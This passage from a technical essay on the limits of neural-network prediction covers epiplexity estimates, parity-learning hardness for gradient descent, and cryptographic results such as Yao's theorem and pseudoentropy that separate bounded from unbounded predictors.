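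Even a perfect code for a trained network wouldn't give the true epiplexity. For a given compute budget, the procedure searches over network sizes, amounts of training data and training settings for the shortest total code, so it finds the best program only among trained networks of certain kinds. The total length of that program is an upper bound on the true minimum, up to small constants, but the split between structure and noise can be wrong in either direction. The estimate of structure is too high if a much shorter program makes the same predictions, and too low if a longer program predicts much better. The estimates are therefore better evidence about what trained networks extract from data than about the bounded optimum.

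### Three rules of equal length

Elementary cellular automata are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. At each step, every cell in a row of binary cells updates based only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on datasets of 100 million tokens to take a random starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

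| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Estimated time-bounded entropy | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly to the optimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Makes no progress | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under all three rules, the starting row fully determines the final row, so the unbounded optimum has zero loss. The rules are also equally short. But the three datasets differ greatly for a network with limited compute, and neither the optimal loss nor the rule length reflects that difference.

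A further experiment with rule 54 tested whether a different kind of program becomes best as the budget grows. It compared a model that predicted the final row directly with a looped model that worked through the intermediate rows. At low budgets, the direct model gave the shorter total description, and its estimated epiplexity rose with compute. Above a certain budget, the looped model gave the shorter description, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped model had probably learned to apply the rule itself. A researcher who trained only direct models would have kept reporting a large amount of structure at budgets where a much shorter program was available.

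Russell and Subramanian speculated that good designs should stay stable over wide ranges of machine speed, except on machines powerful enough to compute the exact answer. Rule 54 fits the exception. It also gives the first view some support, because a large enough budget does lead to the unbounded observer's short program. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon. They think far more compute might reveal simpler programs for natural data, such as direct simulation of the laws of physics, but that this would probably take more compute than any physically possible observer could have.

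### Inferring what the source already knew

Another pair of experiments used data that are easy to produce but require inference to predict, as when a mystery writer picks the murderer first and the reader has to work out who it was. In one, the model saw a 32-cell row with the first h bits missing and had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. Its loss settled at h bits, the entropy of the missing part, so it reached the unbounded optimum. But the compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were in effect trying all 2^h possible completions.

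The other experiment used random sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol's probability depends on the symbol before it. The model received the table of these probabilities with h of its eight columns missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. The program that generated the sequence only had to look up each probability, but to predict well, the model also had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that does both, and its estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

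An unbounded predictor would have to make these inferences too, so the results support Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The compute budget changes how a predictor makes these inferences. With unlimited compute, one short brute-force program can invert any such source, but a predictor with limited compute needs separate methods for different sources, and each method adds to its length.

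### The order of the data

The hash example above showed that the order of the data can matter to a bounded predictor, and Finzi and colleagues tested this on trained networks. They ran rule 30, which is believed to be hard to reverse, for eight steps on random rows. Models that predicted the result from the starting row reached the minimum loss, but models that predicted the starting row from the result stayed above it at every model size.

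They then did the same with a large collection of chess games from Lichess, writing each game with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the final position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while predicting moves that lead to a given position is much harder. With enough compute, the position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that the models predicted it less well but learned more from it. At small budgets the difference disappeared, perhaps because the models had learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

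### Whether the extra structure is useful

If a network that extracts more structure can reuse it elsewhere, epiplexity should predict performance on new tasks. Finzi and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of chess model on two new tasks. The two kinds did about equally well on puzzles that ask for the best next move. The position-first models were significantly more accurate at judging how far ahead one side is in a given position, despite their higher training loss. Familiarity with the notation could also explain this result, because the second task presents positions in the same notation that appeared at the start of every game in the position-first models' training data, but only at the end in the other models' data.

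The comparison across types of data is broader but less direct. In estimates made with models of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the most structure, followed by chess games and then small images, where over 99% of the information was random detail. Language also ranked highest in estimates from published scaling laws, for a trillion tokens of each kind and 10^25 operations. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. But the image estimates rose considerably when a different encoding turned the pictures into higher-level tokens, so the estimates depend on a dataset's format as much as its subject.

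Further evidence comes from a method that adjusts the mix of text during training, favouring sources on which the loss is falling fastest. In an earlier experiment with models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens, this method gave better results on later tasks than ordinary sampling. Finzi and colleagues found that it also gave a higher prequential estimate of epiplexity. That follows almost by construction, since favouring sources with falling losses tends to increase the area under the loss curve. The improvement on later tasks is more informative, but a single comparison can't show that extra structure caused it.

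Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it. In *Financial Epiplexity*, a theoretical paper on markets, Noguer i Alonso (2026) addresses this problem by measuring a model's value to an investor as the improvement in compression of a chosen target, such as future returns, over a benchmark, minus the length of the model's description. By this measure, a model that contains a lot of structure can still score zero.

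## The view that gradient descent sets the limit

Suppose some network of a given size predicts a source perfectly, but no training run finds its weights. The unbounded optimum and the best network of that size then make the same predictions, but trained networks don't match them. According to the third view, such cases are common enough to matter.

Gradient descent computes how the average loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, sometimes only one. Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that networks of polynomial size can represent any function that a program can compute in polynomial time, and that the number of examples they need grows only polynomially with their size.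 But finding the weights with the lowest training error is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method does it in every case.

### A small network that computes parity

The standard example is the parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones among a chosen set of input bits is odd. The learner sees random bit strings, each labeled with the function's output, and has to predict the output for new strings without being told which bits are in the set.

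A small network can compute any parity. Let s be the number of ones in the set. If the set has three bits, the network can output

s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2)

which equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each term takes one ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a set S of any size, one hidden layer of |S| + 1 such units is enough, and the weights stay modest, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show. Scaling up the output brings the log loss as close to zero as we like.

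Working out the set from examples is also easy. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns are whether each bit belongs to the set. With 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine all the unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds them in about a million elementary steps. So the task itself doesn't require a large network, much data or much computing power.

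### Why the gradient hides the target

If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set is the product of its bits. When we multiply the parities of two different sets, every bit that belongs to both cancels, because its square is 1. The result is a product of independent bits that each average zero, so it averages zero too. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated. A guess that uses 49 of the right 50 bits and no others matches the true parity only half the time, so a nearly correct guess gives no feedback that it is close.

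Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Let f(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target, and ∇f the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For the squared loss ½E[(f − h)²],

gradient = E[f ∇f] − E[h ∇f]

Only the last term depends on the target. It consists of correlations between h and the components of ∇f. Because the parities are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the squared correlations of any function with all of them add up to at most that function's own mean square. There are 2^d parities on d bits, so on average over the targets

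‖E[h ∇f]‖² ≤ G² / 2^d

where G² is the mean square length of ∇f. The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every differentiable architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not escape it unless G becomes enormous.

With 100 bits there are 2^100 targets, and the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most 2^−50 (about 10^−15) times G. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to a relative precision of about 2^−24, roughly 70 million times coarser. Higher precision helps only for slightly longer inputs, because every two extra input bits halve the target-dependent part. Estimating an average to within 2^−50 also takes about 2^100 random examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

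In practice, training fails on much shorter inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent every parity on d bits. At around d = 30, accuracy stayed at chance for any reasonable training time. The bound at d = 30 is 2^−15, which 32-bit numbers can resolve, so rounding probably wasn't the cause. Sampling noise is more likely, since detecting a signal that small takes about a billion examples.

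### Sparse parities

A statistical query algorithm receives only approximate averages over the data, not single examples. Gradient descent with imprecise gradients is an algorithm of this kind. To learn the parity of a set of k of the n bits, these algorithms need at least on the order of n^k queries when each answer carries a constant amount of noise.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and n^k is 125,000. The data requirement is much smaller, because a wrong set has an even chance of fitting each new example. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits all of them is below one in a thousand. The gradient bound is also mild, allowing a signal as large as 1/140 of G.

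Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary SGD could find even these small sets, which was still in doubt at the time. They trained feed-forward networks, a simplified transformer and several unusual architectures on sets of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Each type of network reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs, given a suitable learning rate. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n^(ck) for small constants c, close to the limit for statistical query algorithms.

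The loss usually stayed flat for most of training and then fell suddenly, including on the problem with n = 50 and k = 3. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient slightly favoured the right bits from the beginning, and that training amplified this advantage long before the loss changed, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have wrongly thought that the networks had stopped learning. The networks were not searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed at once, and no run in a million trials did.

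These results don't extend to large sets. The growth rate got worse on larger problems, and even at the theoretical limit the work grows exponentially with k. Choosing 50 bits out of 100 gives about 10^29 candidate sets.

### What stochastic gradients can do in principle

The bounds so far apply to averaged gradients. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, so it can carry information about the target however many candidates there are. Abbe and Sandon use this to prove that SGD with one example per step is universal. If some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD on a network of polynomial size learns it to almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The result still holds with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients.

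Abbe and Sandon choose the architecture and the starting weights so that SGD's updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm. The starting weights don't depend on the target, but they do encode a learning method. When the target is a parity function, SGD in effect performs Gaussian elimination. Nobody trains networks this way, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to.

Their negative result concerns gradients averaged over large batches. It uses a quantity called cross-predictability, written C below, which is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For all parities on 100 bits, C is 2^−100. If training adds noise of size σ to gradients computed from batches of m examples, then

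error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4)

where J is the total size of the gradient steps that the same network would take on randomly labelled data. For very large batches on 100-bit parities, the network beats chance by at most 2^−25 times J/σ. With m = 1, the term in brackets exceeds 1 and the bound loses its force, which leaves room for the universality result.

The parity failure therefore depends on batch size, noise, architecture and starting weights as well as on gradient descent. A defender of the compute-bounded view can argue that better designs will keep extending what networks learn in training. The case that gradient descent sets the limit has to rest on how ordinary networks behave when trained from random weights.

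### Ordinary networks

The statistical query bound shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, and it allows the errors in the averages to be adversarial. It therefore doesn't explain why standard training also fails on the parity of all the input bits, a single fixed function that a designer could build in. Shoshani and Shamir prove that training fails on fixed parities for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random Gaussian starting weights and gradient steps with added Gaussian noise. For any fixed parity on a large enough set S, the loss stays within e^(−|S|/18) of its value for a network that always outputs zero, unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponential in |S|. The gradients are so small that the weights follow something close to a random walk.

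This theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Its constants are so large that, with unit-variance noise and a network just wide enough to compute the full parity, it starts to apply only at more than a thousand bits, while training fails in experiments at around 30. The proof also uses a simple loss that rewards correlation with the target.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, claim a similar failure for a much simpler function, the majority vote of a hidden set of bits. They state that after polynomially many queries to an approximate gradient, the squared error of any differentiable model stays close to 1, the error of always answering zero. This can't be right as stated, because a model can do better without any training. If the hidden set contains half the bits, the majority of all the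 bits matches the hidden majority about 75% of the time, so a model that outputs half the overall majority vote (+½ or −½) has a squared error of about 0.75. Majority votes are correlated, so the argument for parity does not apply to them.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) also found evidence against a general failure on majority. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, their transformers reliably learned the majority of all the input bits. They explain what transformers fail to learn by sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output for a given input. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity on every input, while majority has zero sensitivity on most inputs because one flip changes the output only when the vote is nearly tied.

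Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many low-sensitivity inputs once the inputs are long enough. The weights that compute parity at every length therefore have zero volume in weight space, so random initialisation misses them with probability 1. They conclude that such functions are unlearnable, but the volume argument doesn't support this, because training moves the weights away from where they started. The theorem also rules out the function that copies the first bit. It requires a fixed margin of confidence on inputs of unlimited length, so it has little bearing on a task with a fixed maximum length. Their finding that trained transformers keep the bias towards low sensitivity is more direct evidence about training.

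Gradient descent can fail for reasons other than bad local minima, which are points where every small change raises the loss although a much better solution exists elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications. These networks can compute every parity, and gradient descent with imprecise gradients can't learn parities efficiently. Yet if some setting of the weights fits the target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum, and from any point that isn't a global minimum there is a path to lower loss that never goes uphill.

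The difficulty comes from saddle points, flat places from which the loss eventually falls in some direction. For parity on n inputs, Furman and colleagues find a saddle where the loss starts to fall only at order n/2 or higher. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by about 10^−50, so the slope is far too small to follow. Tree tensor networks differ from ordinary networks, which can also have bad local minima, so this result is evidence about a possible mechanism.

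More data can make training worse. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers to compute the parity of about half the bits in a d-bit string. The table gives their accuracy on new strings for d = 18.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps | Steps in proportion to the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 50% | 100% |

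With 10,000 steps and 80,000 examples, the transformer couldn't fit even its training data. The extra examples left the best possible loss unchanged and made the target easier to identify, but they slowed optimisation. A longer run fixed this at d = 18. At d = 22, accuracy reached only 70% with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps, though Gaussian elimination would need only a few dozen examples.

Plain feed-forward networks (MLPs) did better than transformers in Paren's experiments, learning parities up to d = 22 from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps. Transformers handled wrong labels better. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two kinds of network used different learning rates and regularisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. All the models were tiny compared with current language models.

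### Functions that no efficient learner can learn

Gaussian elimination solves parity, so a better training method could close that gap. But if cryptographic assumptions hold, there are other functions that no efficient training method can learn. Kearns and Valiant established this use of cryptography to prove that learning is hard.

The argument uses a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits without the key. Suppose an efficient learner could see examples of such a function and predict its output on new inputs with 51% accuracy. We could give the learner examples from a source that is either the keyed function or truly random, and test its predictions. Its accuracy would be 51% on the keyed function and 50% on the random source, and enough tests would reveal the difference. The learner would therefore give us an efficient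 way to tell the two apart, which the definition rules out.

The argument applies to any learning method and any kind of predictor, so a larger network, a new architecture or a different optimiser makes no difference as long as the total computation stays polynomial. The obstacle is computation rather than data. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits Leslie Valiant with noticing that pseudorandom functions can be learned from polynomially many examples if computation is unlimited. With a 128-bit key and one output bit per input, about 150 examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the key, but finding it could require searching 2^128 possibilities.

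These functions don't need deep circuits. Naor and Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates, assuming that factoring or a related problem is hard. Feed-forward networks can imitate such circuits, so the result applies to them too. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) extends it to learners with quantum computers, under an assumption about lattice problems. In the preprint *Information Loss Is All You Need*, Qian (2026) claims that ReLU networks with only two hidden layers are hard to learn, even when the inputs are uniformly random and every label is correct. The claim assumes that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case.

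A shallow network with the key in its weights computes such a function exactly. If the assumptions hold, the best network of a given size can therefore be far better than any that feasible training will produce. A defender of the bounded optimum can respond by counting training compute toward the limit, but the definition used by Finzi and colleagues still allows short, fast programs that can't feasibly be found, including one that contains the key.

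### Natural targets are not parities

These functions are unlike most things that people train networks to predict, as Abbe and Sandon acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018). They trained a network on 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid with randomly blackened squares, labelled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training images perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. They argued that labels for ordinary photographs are different. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, and that is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to have some correlation with the colour of one pixel, so training can build on that correlation.

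Some functions that contain parities are learnable for the same reason. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network can learn the first term from its correlation with a single bit, then use it to find the second term, and then the third. Paren describes earlier work by Abbe and colleagues on this staircase property, which nearly characterizes the functions of a few bits that SGD can learn with small two-layer networks. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no lower-order terms for the network to learn first.

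How hard parities are to learn also depends on the input distribution. Parities are uncorrelated only when the bits are independent and balanced. Suppose instead that each bit is +1 with probability 0.9, so it averages 0.8, and the target is the parity of three bits. The target's average product with a bit is then 0.8² = 0.64 if the bit is in the set and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if it is not, so simple averages are enough to identify the set. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently under favourable input distributions, and natural data are rarely balanced and independent.

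The objection refutes the claim that gradient descent generally fails, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds everything in natural data that a network of the same size could represent. A network could learn every pattern that has a foothold of this kind and still miss the others. Furman and colleagues consider it an open question which property makes practical targets learnable.

### Learning from intermediate steps

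Extra labels can also provide the missing steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks a set of k small images, each with a line sloping up or down, and trained them to predict whether the number of lines sloping one way was even or odd. One network trained only on the final answer, and the other also received the slope of each line. The network with the slope labels learned much faster, and it trained for 2,500 iterations while the other trained for 20,000. As k grew, the network trained only on the final answer stopped making progress.

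*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that this works for parity itself. The network learns to output intermediate parities, each combining two values, before it outputs the answer. If the set is bits 3, 17 and 20, the network first outputs the parity of bits 3 and 17, then combines that result with bit 20. With 100 bits, the first step has 4,950 possible pairs, so the bound on the gradient allows a signal of up to 1/70 of G, compared with 2^−50 for the whole problem. With labels for every intermediate result, a simple recurrent network learns parity in a polynomial number of updates.

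Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, obtained a stronger result for a one-layer transformer. A single gradient update is enough if training supplies the correct earlier steps whenever the network predicts the next one (teacher forcing). The network can also learn efficiently from steps it generates itself, provided it uses additional data to check them. They also proved that any gradient method with finite precision needs many iterations if there are no intermediate steps.

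Training on text already resembles teacher forcing, because a language model predicts each token of a worked solution from the true tokens before it. Where people write out their reasoning, a target that would otherwise be too hard to learn may become a series of easy ones. The hardness proofs based on cryptography assume that the learner sees only inputs and outputs, so they don't apply if the text includes the intermediate steps. But some text omits those steps, such as a list of large numbers and their prime factors.

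### Measuring how often training misses

Parity and pseudorandom functions prove that training can fail to find a better network even when one exists, but they don't show how often this happens on real data. To measure that, we need cases where someone knows a better network with the same architecture and size as the trained one.

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compile known algorithms directly into the weights of graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, and compare the result with trained networks. Their architecture can represent both breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, and depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backtracking. The trained networks learned breadth-first search better than depth-first search, even after the researchers removed differences in the length and complexity of the examples.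 They suggest that gradient descent favours algorithms that can run in parallel, though they call this hypothesis preliminary.

A full test would repeat this comparison on many tasks that matter in real text, such as arithmetic, tracking who has what in a story, and following the rules of a programming language. For each task, researchers would compile a network that reaches a known loss, then train the same architecture from random weights with increasing amounts of data and computation. They would also continue training from the compiled weights, to check that the solution is stable and that the training loss favours it. If the difference in loss between the trained and compiled networks shrank steadily with scale, the problem described by the third view would be temporary. If the difference persisted on many ordinary tasks, gradient descent would be the binding limit for those tasks.

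Nobody can specify the best weights for text as a whole, so the evidence can only come from comparing training methods. Paren found that a transformer learned parity better when it trained on a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of its steps, and on the rest only after that. The architecture and the number of steps were the same as in the ordinary run, so that run had missed a better solution that the network could have reached. A similar improvement on text, from reordering the examples or temporarily adding labels for intermediate steps, would prove that ordinary training of a language model also misses better weights. Failing to find such an improvement would prove little, because better weights might still exist that no known method can find.

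## What cryptography proves about the gap between the two optima

A small network can predict a pseudorandom function if its weights contain the key. If every document is generated from a fresh random key, the weights have nothing useful to store. Cryptographers have proved, under one assumption, that every efficient predictor falls far short of the unbounded optimum on such documents, whatever its weights and however they were found. They have also shown that if the assumption is false, the gap almost disappears for a wide class of sources.

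### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

The assumption is that one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if a program can compute it in polynomial time, but any polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x) for a random n-bit x has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Negligible means that, for every k, the chance is below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography.

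The output of a one-way function can still be partly predictable. If f is one-way, so is the function that outputs f(x) followed by a thousand zeros. A pseudorandom generator has no such patterns that an efficient algorithm could find. It is an efficient program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. A distinguisher D is an algorithm that reads n bits and outputs yes or no, and its advantage is

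|Pr[D(G(s)) = yes] − Pr[D(u) = yes]|

where s is a random seed and u is a string of n truly random bits. G is a pseudorandom generator if every polynomial-time distinguisher has a negligible advantage. A distinguisher might count the ones, try to compress the string, or use it as the source of randomness in another program. For example, Finzi and colleagues point out that if the sorting algorithm quicksort took measurably longer with the generator's bits than with random bits, its running time would distinguish the two.

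Liu and Pass describe a simple generator built from a one-way permutation f. The seed consists of a string s and a random choice of some of its positions. The generator outputs f(s), the list of positions, and the parity of the bits of s in those positions. The first two parts are exactly random, because f is one-to-one. They also determine the parity, but Goldreich and Levin proved that an efficient algorithm that guessed it noticeably better than half the time could be used to recover s from f(s). Because f is one-way, no such algorithm exists, so the output passes every efficient test even though it is one bit longer than the seed. To get a longer string, we can set one bit aside, use the rest as the next seed, and repeat. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later used a more complicated construction to build a generator from any one-way function.

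### Yao's theorem

A distinguisher reads the whole string, while a language model predicts one token at a time. This difference doesn't matter here, because Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that no efficient distinguisher can tell a generator's output from random bits exactly when no efficient predictor can guess any bit from the bits before it with probability noticeably above one half.

In one direction, a predictor that beats chance on some bit gives a distinguisher that outputs yes when the predictor's guess matches that bit. The argument is like the one above about learning pseudorandom functions.

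The other direction uses a hybrid argument. Suppose D answers yes more often on the generator's output than on random strings, by a margin of ε. Let H_i be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are random, so that H_0 is entirely random and H_n is the generator's full output. Let p_i be the probability that D answers yes on H_i. Then

ε = p_n − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_n − p_(n−1))

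The sum has n terms, so at least one of them, say p_i − p_(i−1), is ε/n or more. The strings H_(i−1) and H_i differ only in whether bit i is random or comes from the generator, so D's output must carry some information about that bit.

To predict bit i, take the first i − 1 bits of the generator's output, append a random bit r, fill the remaining places with random bits, and run D. If D answers yes, predict r, and otherwise predict the opposite bit. Let a be the probability that D answers yes when r equals the true bit, and b the probability when it doesn't. Then p_i = a, and p_(i−1) = (a + b)/2 because a random bit is right half the time. The prediction is correct with probability

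½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2 = ½ + (p_i − p_(i−1)) ≥ ½ + ε/n

For a string of a million bits and a distinguisher with an advantage of 0.1, this guarantees that some bit can be predicted with probability 0.5000001. That edge lowers the log loss on that bit by only about 3 × 10^−14 bits. It still counts as a failure under the asymptotic definition, because dividing a non-negligible advantage by the string's length, which is polynomial, leaves it non-negligible.

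Yao's theorem also implies that a generator's output is just as unpredictable from right to left, because any test of the reversed string is also a test of the original. Order mattered for the hash documents because they contained the input as well as the output.

*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) states a version that fits language models more directly. Let X be a context of n bits and Y a token of ℓ bits, where ℓ grows no faster than log n, so the vocabulary size is polynomial in n. Given X, no efficient test can tell Y from a uniformly random token if and only if no efficient algorithm can guess Y with probability noticeably above 1/2^ℓ.

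### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

A generator with a 256-bit seed has at most 2^256 different outputs, so even if it stretches the seed to a million bits, the entropy of its output is at most 256 bits. An unbounded predictor can try every seed, which limits its total loss to at most 256 bits, almost all of it near the beginning. An efficient predictor can do almost no better than assigning even odds to every bit, for a total loss of about a million bits. The optimal loss per bit of output is therefore about 0.000256 for the unbounded predictor and about 1 for the efficient one.

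Finzi and colleagues prove this in terms of time-bounded entropy H (the bits that the best fast program leaves unpredicted) and epiplexity S (the length of that program). Suppose no polynomial-time test has an advantage greater than ε against the generator. Then, for a polynomial time limit and a fixed constant c,

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c

S ≤ c + nε

With a million bits and an ε of one in a billion, H is more than 999,997 bits.

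The proof turns any good predictor into a distinguisher. Let P be a program that assigns probabilities to n-bit strings within the time limit. For each t from 1 to n, a test accepts a string x if P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), so that encoding x with P saves at least t bits. Since P's probabilities add up to one, the test accepts at most 2^(n−t) strings, a fraction 2^−t of all n-bit strings. It therefore accepts the generator's output with probability at most 2^−t + ε, since otherwise it would distinguish that output from random strings with an advantage greater than ε. Adding up these probabilities over t shows that encoding with P saves less than 2 + nε bits on average.

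The bound on epiplexity follows by subtraction. A program of constant length can give every string the same probability, so the best program's length and its loss add up to at most n + c bits. The loss is nearly n bits, so the program's length is at most about a constant. A time limit made the best program for the Game of Life longer, but here it makes nearly all the information in the string count as noise.

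This result also covers networks with unusually good weights. Finzi and colleagues assume that the generator is secure against non-uniform algorithms, which can use a polynomial amount of advice prepared in advance for each input length. A network's weights count as such advice, even if finding them took unlimited computation. The gap is therefore between the unbounded optimum and the best network of polynomial size, so better training cannot close it.

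### Entropy that only efficient observers see

Almost all the apparent randomness in a generator's output comes from limits on computation. Other sources can mix true randomness, simple patterns and hidden structure. Pseudoentropy, introduced by Håstad and colleagues, measures how random such a source looks to efficient tests. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) explains that a random variable has pseudoentropy of at least k if there is another variable, with true entropy of at least k, that no efficient test can tell apart from it. The generator's output above has at most 256 bits of true entropy but has a million bits of pseudoentropy.

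In a simple example, a token has three bits. The first is a fresh coin toss, the second repeats a bit of the previous token, and the third is the next bit of a pseudorandom generator. The context contains enough of the generator's earlier output to determine its seed. Given the context, the token's true entropy is 1 bit, from the coin toss. Its pseudoentropy is 2 bits, because an efficient observer can't distinguish the generator's bit from another coin toss.

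Vadhan and Zheng proved that this difference is exactly the excess loss of the best efficient predictor. For a context X, a token Y of at most order log n bits, and any k ≥ 0, two statements are equivalent, up to negligible terms:

- Some variable Z is indistinguishable from Y to efficient tests that also see X, and H(Z|X) ≥ H(Y|X) + k.
- Every efficient predictor has a divergence of at least k from the true distribution of Y given X.

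The divergence is the KL term of the log loss. In the three-bit example, it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit per token.

Their companion theorem concerns the chance of guessing the whole token correctly. In the example, the best efficient guess is right one time in four. Two coin tosses would give the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish true randomness from computational difficulty. The divergence is zero for two coin tosses and one bit for this token.

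Half of the Vadhan–Zheng theorem has a short proof. Suppose Z is indistinguishable from Y, and let q be any efficient predictor. Since q's log loss can be computed efficiently, its average must be nearly the same on Y as on Z, or the loss could be used to distinguish them. No predictor can have a loss below H(Z|X) on Z, so q's loss on Y is at least about H(Z|X) too. The proof needs a small adjustment for predictors that give some tokens almost no probability, because log loss has no upper limit and rare events can therefore affect the average too much.

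### The best efficient predictor

The other half requires a suitable Z. Hu and Vadhan obtain it by sampling tokens from an efficient predictor s. They construct s so that tests of a given size can't tell its samples from true tokens, even if the tests can see the probabilities that s assigned. Such a test can compute the log loss of s. The loss must therefore be nearly the same on true tokens as on tokens sampled from s itself, where it equals the entropy of s. If g* is the true conditional distribution, subtracting its entropy from both gives

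H(s) − H(g*) ≈ KL(g*‖s)

If every efficient predictor has a divergence of at least k, then s does too, and its samples have about k bits more entropy than the true tokens.

The same equation shows why the best efficient predictor is also the highest-entropy distribution that efficient tests can't distinguish from the true distribution. No efficient predictor can have a loss much below H(s), because samples from s are indistinguishable from true tokens. No indistinguishable distribution can have an entropy much above H(s), because s would then have a noticeably higher loss on it than on true tokens. In the three-bit example, s gives probability 1/4 to each of the four tokens with the correct repeated bit. It therefore gives both values of the generator's bit equal probability, even though the context determines that bit.

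The regularity lemma explains how such a predictor can exist when the true distribution is hard to compute. For a given class of tests, any function with values between 0 and 1 has a simpler substitute that the tests can't distinguish from it, to within an error ε (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024, *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*). Building the substitute takes only about 1/ε² uses of tests from the class. A standard method starts with a crude guess and corrects it each time a test detects a difference. Each correction brings the guess closer to the original function by at least a minimum amount, so the process has to end.

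Casacuberta and colleagues derived the coincidence from multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within many groups of contexts. That method is practical only for small vocabularies, because the number of groups can grow like (1/ε)^(L−1) for a vocabulary of L tokens. With 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, that number has 50,000 digits. Hu and Vadhan use weaker conditions, and the size of their predictor grows only polynomially with L. A single predictor also works for several performance measures, including log loss and the chance of a correct guess.

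Hu and Vadhan stress the order of the quantifiers. For every test size T and error ε, there is a predictor that passes all tests of that size. They do not claim that a single polynomial-size predictor passes all polynomial-size tests. The predictor may have to be larger than the tests, with a size of order

(T log L)/ε² + L · poly(1/ε, log L)

where poly stands for some fixed polynomial. With 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the first term alone is about 100,000 times T, ignoring constants. A test larger than the predictor may detect its errors, and a larger predictor can then pass that test.

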